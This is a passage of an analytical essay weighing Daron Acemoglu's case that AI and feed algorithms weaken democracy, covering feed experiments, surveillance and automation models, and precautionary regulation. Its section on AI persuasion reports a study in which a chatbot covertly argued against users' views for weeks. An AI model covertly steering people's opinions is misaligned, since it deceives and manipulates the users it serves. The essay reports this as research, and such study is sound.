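Two more recent experiments on X did find effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly gave nearly 5,000 American users a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who moved the other way did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

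Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. When the extension moved down posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, users' feelings towards that party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. When it moved such posts up, users' feelings cooled by about as much.

These results support Acemoglu's view that the design of a feed can influence politics, but they give less support to his account of how it does so. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift to the right, with no increase in hostility between the parties. It is worrying that one company has this power, but the models predict that voters will move further apart, not that they will shift in one direction. The results from Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the amount of hostility people see matters, perhaps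 more than whether they see the other side at all.

The null results from 2020 do not refute the models either. Each experiment changed the feeds of a small fraction of users while everyone else, including politicians and newspapers, carried on as before. The models describe what happens when a platform changes the whole network and parties respond. Three months is also a short time to undo views people have formed over years. For the same reasons, the experiments can't confirm the larger effects that Acemoglu fears.

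Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that the small fringe who see a lot of it usually look for it. They say commentators have blamed social media for broad social problems without good evidence, and they want platforms to concentrate on the fringe.

If they are right, studying the average voter is not the best way to find harm, because a feed could do terrible damage through a few people while hardly changing the average opinion. Acemoglu's strongest examples are of this kind. He and Johnson point to Myanmar, where Facebook became the main medium for organising violence against the Rohingya, and to research that links Trump's anti-Muslim tweets to a rise in hate crimes.

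### How well AI persuades

Chatbots can influence people more directly, because they can argue with each person individually. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Secret persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

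This challenges the view that hidden influence is the main danger, which the model of manipulation might suggest. However, the chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, and it was not exploiting a weakness it had learned from millions of similar users. The 21 points are perhaps the more alarming number, because they show that AI can change minds without hiding anything if people are willing to have the conversation, and a rule about feeds would not prevent that.

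### Rules for feeds

Acemoglu's simplest proposal is to get rid of algorithmic feeds. He said on Conversations with Tyler that users would see only posts from friends and from outlets they had chosen, in chronological order, as on Myspace. He accepts that TikTok could not exist under this rule. He told Bloomberg that Facebook would still work, though its finances would change. PPC Land notes that advertising auctions are ranking systems too, and Acemoglu has not explained how the rule would treat them.

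His own model supports this proposal only indirectly. A chronological feed stops the platform from separating people, but it doesn't mix them, and most people's friends already share many of their views. The experiments also found that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy material in 2020, and that on X the algorithm's effects persisted under them because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. A ban might do more for people who join a platform later than for those already on it.

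The model fits better with another of his proposals, a minimum level of exposure to opposing views. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a cap on how much more often a platform connects users within a political camp than across camps. They find that a suitably chosen cap reduces misinformation when articles are unreliable. When articles are reliable, the platform already wants to mix users, so the regulator should not intervene. The cap would be difficult to enforce in practice because someone would have to classify users by their politics. Platforms probably do this already, but many people would be uneasy about a government checking the classifications.

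The same paper shows how other sensible rules can backfire. If a regulator removes some false articles, users rightly trust the remaining articles more. In the example above, removing fewer than a quarter of the false articles helps. Removing between a quarter and a half makes things worse than doing nothing, because the platform responds by showing the remaining false ones to everybody. Removing more than half helps again. Requiring platforms to reveal where an article came from can fail in a similar way, since each user may assume that somebody else has checked it. And if a regulator sets a very strict limit on misinformation but rarely audits, the platform may prefer to break the limit and risk the fine.

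### A tax on digital advertising

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson proposed a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue, starting when a company's annual revenue from it passes $500 million. The tax would at first apply only to revenue from the United States. They would tax revenue rather than profits because multinational companies can easily move profits to tax havens. They would exempt subscriptions. They say their aim is to change how platforms make money, not to raise revenue.

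The economist Paul Romer had earlier proposed a tax starting at $5 billion to give large companies a reason to break up. Acemoglu and Johnson chose a much lower threshold because they think smaller platforms with the same business model can do the same damage. For the same reason, they doubt that more competition would help.

A 50% tax on revenue would exceed Meta's operating margin, which according to PPC Land was 31% in the second quarter of 2026, after years between 40% and 48%. Unless Meta could pass much of the tax on to advertisers, it would lose money on most of the advertisements it sold in America. The proposal is therefore closer to a ban on the business model than to an ordinary tax, and Acemoglu and Johnson seem to intend this. They compare it with the long effort to reduce smoking.

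Advertisers would bear some of the cost. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, objected to a Maryland proposal to tax digital advertising at only 2.5% to 10%. It estimated that cheap digital advertising saved the state's businesses and consumers $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion a year. Acemoglu and Johnson would reply that companies do much of their advertising just to cancel out each other's efforts. That is true of established brands, but less so of new, unknown businesses.

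Users would have to pay too, or go without. Aridor and colleagues report that many people gain a great deal from social media and become better informed by using it. If subscriptions replaced free services, poorer people would be the most likely to leave, even though the programme is meant to give working people a larger say. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research suggesting that many active users stay only because everyone else is there and would prefer the platform not to exist, so they might be glad to see it shrink. But a subscription service also has a reason to hold people's attention, at least so that they renew, so the tax would weaken but not remove the incentive to build addictive feeds.

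### Does free speech protect a ranking?

Acemoglu would like to be a free speech absolutist and also regulate social media. He told Cowen that he would never restrict what Cowen says, only what powerful companies do with it. He thinks it is manipulation, and no longer speech, when an algorithm picks out and amplifies the worst of what people say.

Cowen replied that publishers and the printing press had "weaponized Marx and Lenin for many decades", with consequences far worse than anything social media has done, and that liberals still defend a free press. Acemoglu agreed that they should. He said the printing press had also contributed to the wars of religion, but that societies had adjusted to it very well by the 1980s. He argued that algorithms are different because they can find a particular person's weakness and "fan the flames". He added that he might change his mind in ten years if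 education and social norms caught up.

His reply contains two arguments that lead to different rules. The first, that people have not yet adapted, supports a temporary rule, and it is unclear why the early printing press would not have justified one too. The second, that software exploits individual weaknesses, supports a rule aimed at personalisation. A platform could still rank posts, as long as everyone saw the same ranking, much as a newspaper has one front page. The second argument is stronger and a better answer to Cowen, since no printer could tailor a pamphlet to each reader's fears, but it supports a narrower rule than the one Acemoglu proposes.

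American law has not settled the question. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive activity when the platform is applying its own content standards. It did not decide whether this also holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. On 5 August 2026, according to PPC Land, a federal judge in California ruled that ranking posts by predicted engagement is not editorial judgment, and refused to block a state law that Meta, TikTok and Google had challenged. The judge's distinction is close to Acemoglu's, but the ruling came at a preliminary stage and concerned feeds for minors, whom courts have often allowed states to protect more strictly than adults.

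European regulators have gone further in regulating platform design. In 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok, and then Facebook and Instagram, had broken the Digital Services Act through addictive design. It faulted TikTok's recommender system, among other features. Meta could face a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover. These cases are about compulsive use, so they don't test Acemoglu's claims about voters. The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. This is a milder version of his rule, because users who prefer the personalized feed can keep it.

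## How surveillance and automation weaken citizens, and the case for regulating early

Well-informed voters still need some way to make rulers listen. In work going back to 2000, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that elites have often shared power because they feared mass protests or strikes if they refused. AI may weaken both threats, because governments can use it to identify protesters and employers can use it to replace workers.

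Acemoglu thinks democracies need protest too, and cites the American civil rights movement. The country was democratic at the federal level, but elections did little to end the Jim Crow laws that denied Black Southerners their rights. Even federal politicians who opposed those laws disliked the protests at first, because any action would provoke a backlash from Southern politicians. Acemoglu thinks reform would probably have come later without civil disobedience.

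### What happens when the state can identify protesters

*Harms of AI* includes a simple model of protest. The elite announce a policy, and citizens decide whether to protest. If the protest succeeds, citizens get the policy they want, and if it fails, the announced policy stands. The state punishes only the protesters it can identify.

The numbers in this example are invented. Policies run from 0, the citizens' ideal, to 1, the elite's. The chance that a protest succeeds equals the share of citizens who join it. A citizen's anger equals the value of the announced policy, and she protests if her anger outweighs the personal burden of taking part plus the punishment she expects. These burdens are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across citizens, and being punished counts as 0.5.

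| Share of citizens the state can identify | Policy the elite announce | Share who protest | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 48% | 0.26 |
| 8% | just under 0.40 | none | 0.40 |

Without surveillance, half the citizens protest, so a policy of 0.50 survives half the time and the average outcome is 0.25. Little changes when the state can identify 2% of citizens, because in such a large crowd each protester faces only about a 4% risk. At 8%, the risk is high enough to keep some citizens at home, which raises the risk for those who still protest and persuades more of them to stay at home. The protest collapses completely if the policy is milder than 0.40, so the elite announce a policy just below 0.40, which is certain to survive.

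Acemoglu draws the stronger conclusion that better surveillance leads the elite to withdraw concessions and announce a harsher policy, but in this example they announce a milder one. His conclusion depends on a sign error. His formula for how turnout responds to a harsher policy divides by 1 + ψΓ/c̄², where ψ is the share of citizens the state can identify, Γ is the punishment and c̄ is turnout. Differentiating his equation gives a denominator of 1 − ψΓ/c̄² instead. The plus sign appears in the 2021 working paper and remains in the Oxford Handbook chapter.

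With the plus sign, surveillance makes protest turnout less sensitive to policy, so the elite can choose a harsher policy with little risk. With the minus sign, each extra protester makes protest safer for the others, and a slightly harsher policy can bring out a crowd. The elite may then prefer a policy just mild enough to keep everyone at home. After the correction, a weaker claim still holds: the elite can always expect an outcome at least as close to their ideal as before, because better surveillance can only reduce turnout at any given policy.

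This makes the harm harder to see, because a government with good surveillance might look moderate and face no protests, even though its citizens would have won more if it had not been watching them.

Acemoglu leaves voting out of the model for simplicity and says that including it would not change the main message. Voting would at least give citizens a way to resist that facial recognition can't deter, as long as the ballot is secret. Identifying protesters has no effect if the punishment, Γ, is zero, so courts that protect peaceful protesters can achieve much of what a ban on facial recognition would, though they may find it harder to stop an employer from recognising a protester.

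### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 local events in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as for a change of leader, and threats, such as to boycott. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

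Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most of it. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. When unrest was breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether a given prefecture would have some too. They found that weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition. An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and the same increase in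 AI and cameras combined cut it by half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

Unlike the weather, police purchases of AI are not random, and forces that buy a lot of it may also repress people in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including police hiring and the career incentives of local officials, and none explained the result. But their estimate of one-quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about a half. They also say they do not believe that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

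The study supports only part of Acemoglu's argument. Because it measures unrest, it can show that surveillance keeps people quiet, but not that officials then offer them less.

It better supports another of Acemoglu's claims, that demand for harmful uses of AI also affects what researchers develop. Companies that won their first security contract after a period of local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including software for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its citizens can therefore help make its AI industry more competitive, and other governments can buy the resulting products.

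### Surveillance in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found that the features that help governments control people were similar in democracies and autocracies, though in varying combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly. Governments used administrative data collected for other purposes in law enforcement, gaps in the law left misuse undeterred, and staff ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge.

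Sania and colleagues' findings complicate Acemoglu's preference for decentralisation. They found that fragmented systems can be dangerous too, because responsibility is divided among so many organisations that none is accountable for the whole. In a country with hundreds of independent police forces, for example, there may be nobody who can say who has searched for a particular car.

Six cases can't show how common these problems are, especially since the researchers could study only systems with enough public information in English. They also didn't measure whether surveillance kept anyone away from a protest. So there is evidence that, in democracies, governments have the tools and safeguards are weak, but not yet that citizens have lost power as a result.

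### When employers can do without workers

*Harms of AI* also models what happens when workers stop cooperating. In the model, the owners of capital have most of the political power. Workers withdraw their cooperation and produce less if their wages and transfers from the owners fall short of the income they expect. Acemoglu uses the transfers to represent both redistribution and wider concessions to democracy, such as less lobbying.

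Suppose that one unit of capital and one of labour together produce an output of 1. Workers demand 0.75 and are half as productive if they don't get it. With 30% of tasks automated, the workers' market wage is 0.70. The owners can raise it by 0.05 to meet the demand and keep 0.25. If they refuse, output falls to 0.62 and their 30% share of it is worth only 0.18, so they concede.

When 50% of tasks are automated, the owners still get 0.25 if they concede, but they now get 0.35 if they refuse, which is half of an output of 0.71. Refusing makes society much poorer and cuts the workers' income by more than half, but it leaves the owners better off. The owners switch from conceding to refusing when automation reaches about 38% of tasks.

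In these figures, owners who refuse get only capital's share of output. Acemoglu describes their payoff the same way, but his formula gives them all the output, including what workers earn. Under that formula, they would get 0.62 by refusing even at 30%, and would have no reason to concede in either case. Correcting the formula does not overturn his main results. Automation that adds little to output still makes owners more willing to refuse, and once automation is high enough, they always refuse.

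In the example, automation adds nothing to output, like the "so-so" technologies that worry Acemoglu. With three times as much capital, automation would raise output. The owners would then lose more if cooperation broke down, so they would keep meeting the workers' demand until nearly 80% of tasks were automated. This assumes that workers in a richer society would still ask for only 0.75, which is doubtful. So the mediocre AI that Acemoglu expects could harm democracy at a much lower level of automation than a brilliant AI would. But a brilliant AI might take over far more tasks, which is the danger behind his 2026 warning to Lichtenberg about mass joblessness.

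Political scientists have made a similar argument about oil states, where rulers can live off exports and depend less on their citizens' work or taxes. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and is still very democratic. Strong institutions may protect a country even when its elite could safely ignore the workers.

This model leaves out protest, just as the protest model leaves out work. Citizens can still march after losing their jobs or strike while under surveillance, so they would be weakest where AI had removed both threats.

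AI can also weaken people who keep their jobs. An employer who can't see who is working hard has to pay well enough that workers fear losing the job. An employer who can monitor them cheaply can pay them less. In Acemoglu's model of monitoring, firms do too much of it, because additional monitoring moves money from workers to owners without producing anything.

### New jobs and pro-worker AI

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, expects AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies did. Acemoglu agrees that new tasks saved workers in the past but denies that they appear automatically.

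Cowen objects that labour's share of national income has been fairly stable. This is a serious problem for Acemoglu because, in his model, labour's share is the share of tasks that are not automated. If that share hasn't fallen much, workers should be about as hard to do without as before.

In Acemoglu's theory, labour's share of income stays stable when new tasks keep pace with automation, so its past stability does not guarantee that it will last. Workers may also lose power before the share falls, since he points out that employers can use the mere threat of AI to bargain down wages. And because labour's share includes the pay of executives and software engineers, it can hold steady while most workers' part of it shrinks. These are good reasons not to be complacent, but if Cowen is right about the figures, Acemoglu is warning of something that may happen and that he can't yet show in the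 national accounts.

Acemoglu's remedy is pro-worker AI. In his Senate testimony, he argued that trying to build machines that equal people at every mental task distracts developers from tools that help people make decisions and take on more complex work. The automation model may explain why he doesn't rely on redistribution alone. A generous basic income would last only as long as the people paying for it saw a reason to continue, whereas workers whom employers need have some leverage of their own.

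Acemoglu accepts that a regulator may struggle to identify pro-worker AI, because it can be hard to distinguish a tool that creates new tasks from one that replaces junior staff and makes their managers more productive. He regards this as a measurement problem that more research could reduce.

Automating the dull half of a job can do harm if workers learn from doing that half. A junior lawyer who never reads the contracts, for example, may in time become a worse senior lawyer. In another of Acemoglu's models, workers divide their time equally between two tasks and produce 1 unit of output. Firms then adopt AI for the first task because it costs 0.45 a unit, compared with 0.50 for a worker's time. But if workers who no longer do the first task become 10% worse at the second, output after paying for the AI falls to 0.99. A company that sells the AI bears none of this loss.

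### Regulating before the harm is proved

Governments usually wait for evidence of harm before they restrict a technology, and correct their mistakes later. Acemoglu thinks this is risky when the harm is to democracy, because voters, journalists and protesters are the people who would demand the correction. If AI weakens them, a country may recognise its mistake and be unable to correct it. He therefore favours precautionary regulation, particularly of AI that affects political debate and democratic politics.

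Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a more formal argument for adopting new technologies slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors can't switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

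Waiting is valuable because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen. In their numerical example, society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one does, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, and the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should go first. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, every sector should have adopted the new one after about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, that takes almost 60 years.

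Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly when the damage from a disaster exceeds what the technology produces. One reason is their assumption that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, as it might if better language models wrote better disinformation. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison. With smaller damages, faster growth means faster adoption. The early abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) did not yet include the condition that damages be large.

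These long delays depend on the starting point, so the 40-year figure shouldn't be read as advice about AI in 2026. The example begins with a new technology no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first. In the slower-growth case, the formula implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years. If the new technology were 20% better from the start, that sector should wait only about 3 years, and the last sector about 35.

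A more important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans's point about experimentation applies here, since people discover many faults only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach society about misuse or safe use, but they leave this to later work. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

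In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage it does to others. A tax on using the technology can slow adoption, but a single rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt it. This is a problem if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, and Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media as a possible case. They suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely while high-risk ones wait until it has proved fairly safe.

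Such rules suit schools and social media better than surveillance. A tax may restrain a company, but a police force that buys facial recognition is part of the state that would collect the tax. The model has a planner who wants what is best for society, whereas in the protest model the people in power benefit from the harm. Courts and legislatures with some independence from the government therefore need to limit police surveillance while they still have that independence. This is a good argument for acting early that doesn't depend on any estimate of how fast AI will improve.

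The economist John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution, takes the opposite view in his essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax". His thesis, quoted in Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*, is that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy". He expects free competition in the media, universities and civil society to deal with AI's ill effects, as it did in earlier technological revolutions. Cochrane also made the objection about unforeseeable effects in the Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. The post reprints his conclusion, where he uses Acemoglu as his example of the thinking he opposes.

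Cochrane has a point, since a government with power over AI could use it against its critics. Anyone who accepts the narrow corridor argument should worry about that too. But his remedy assumes that the press and civil society will stay strong enough to respond, which Acemoglu doubts. Competition also does little to limit police surveillance, because companies competing to sell facial recognition to the police will improve the technology.

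Acemoglu has himself written about the harm governments do when they block useful inventions. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), he and Robinson describe how Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine, and how the rulers of Austria and Russia held back railways. They argue these rulers feared losing power. Elizabeth's stated reason was that the machine would take work from her poor subjects, and a supporter of pro-worker AI might make a similar argument today.

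A precautionary rule is safer if the people who impose it don't benefit from keeping it. Limits on police use of facial recognition at protests easily meet this condition because they restrict the government itself, and they cost the economy very little. A general slowdown of workplace AI is harder to defend because it could protect established companies and professions from competition, giving them a strong reason to keep saying that the danger had not passed.
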